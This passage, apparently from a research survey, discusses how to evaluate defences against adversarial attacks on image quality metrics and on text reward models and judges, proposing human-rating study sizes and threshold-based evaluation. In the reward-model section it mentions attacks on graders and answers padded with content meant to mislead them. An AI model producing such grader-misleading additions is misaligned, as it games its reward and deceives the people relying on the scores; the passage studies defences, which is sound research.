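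*Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) asked 775 people to compare clean face images with noisy versions, and collected 39,680 ratings across 1,200 pairs, or about 33 per pair. Control pairs, which showed the same clean image twice, averaged 4.49 out of 5. A rating of 4.4 for an attacked image would therefore mean almost no visible loss, though without the control pairs it might look like a small loss.

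Purified images also need human ratings, because viewers can like an image whose score is still far from the original. In the purification study by Gushchin and colleagues, Real-ESRGAN was among the methods viewers liked most, but LinearityIQA's scores after Real-ESRGAN purification differed from the original scores by 36% on average, more than after almost any other method.

A fuller study would have people rate four versions of each image: the original, the attacked image, and cleaned versions of both. The rating of the attacked image is the correct target because that is the image submitted. Ratings of the cleaned versions would show whether an error comes from the cleaning step or the metric. With 100 images and 30 ratings per version, the study would need 12,000 ratings, less than a third of what the face study collected.

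Without such ratings, researchers can easily mistake a plausible result for a correct one. Shumitskaya and colleagues, for example, describe the falling scores of FS-IQA under strong attacks as matching human perception. But if viewers would take off 5 points for the visible noise and the metric's score falls by 20, the defence has replaced the attack's error with a score that is 15 points too low.

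### Reward models and judges

The three targets also apply to text, and for a reward model the ranking of the answers matters most. Consistency training has already improved stability without improving judgement. On the safety pairs in *reWordBench*, rewording reduced the model's accuracy by less after training than before, but the trained model was slightly less accurate on the reworded pairs than the untrained one.

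Human checks have only partly tested whether hardened text graders judge quality correctly. In the Adv-RM experiments, people rated the attacks but not the chat models trained with the hardened reward model. Zhao and colleagues compared their trained judge with people only on ordinary answers. Answers that combine real work with something added to mislead the grader are harder to check, because people may disagree about how much the addition should lower the score.

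A direct test would have the defended and undefended reward models each choose the best of many answers, including manipulated ones, and ask people which choice they prefer. About 400 comparisons would measure the preference to within five percentage points, but confirming a lead of four percentage points, like the one a language-model judge found in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, would take around 2,000, not counting ties. The raters should know the subject well enough to notice mistakes in a fluent answer.

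### Where a fixed threshold decides

Score stability is a sensible goal in its own right when a decision depends on one input and a fixed threshold. A website might accept photographs with a score of at least 60, or an encoder might choose the smallest file that reaches a target score. A safety classifier with a threshold works similarly, because it doesn't have to rank two dangerous answers if it should block both.

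In the five-image example, two images would pass a threshold of 60 on human ratings. The offset defence keeps the images in perfect order but wrongly passes the third image as well, because it raises that image's score from 50 to 68. No images pass under the scrambling or constant defences.

If every upload scored 18 points too high, the website could raise its threshold to 78 and make all five decisions correctly. But if only attacked images keep the extra 18 points, the higher threshold would wrongly reject an unattacked photograph that scores 65. No single threshold works for both groups, so the website needs a defence that returns attacked images to their original scores.

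Even then, the average shift in score is a poor guide to how many admission decisions are wrong. With a threshold of 60, an image that scored 40 before the attack needs 20 more points to be admitted, while one that scored 59 needs only 1. Only upward shifts help a cheat gain admission, and downward shifts harm honest users whose photographs score just above the threshold. A developer should therefore count wrong admissions and wrong rejections near the threshold separately. The website could also defend against small attacks by applying the threshold to the certified lower bound from median smoothing instead of the score.

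At best, a defence keeps a metric as accurate as it was before the attack. MANIQA ranked clean photographs well, but its scores were 26 points from the human ratings, so applying a threshold taken from those ratings to its scores would have led to many wrong decisions even without an attack. A developer would need to fit the metric's scores to human ratings before it made sense to defend them.
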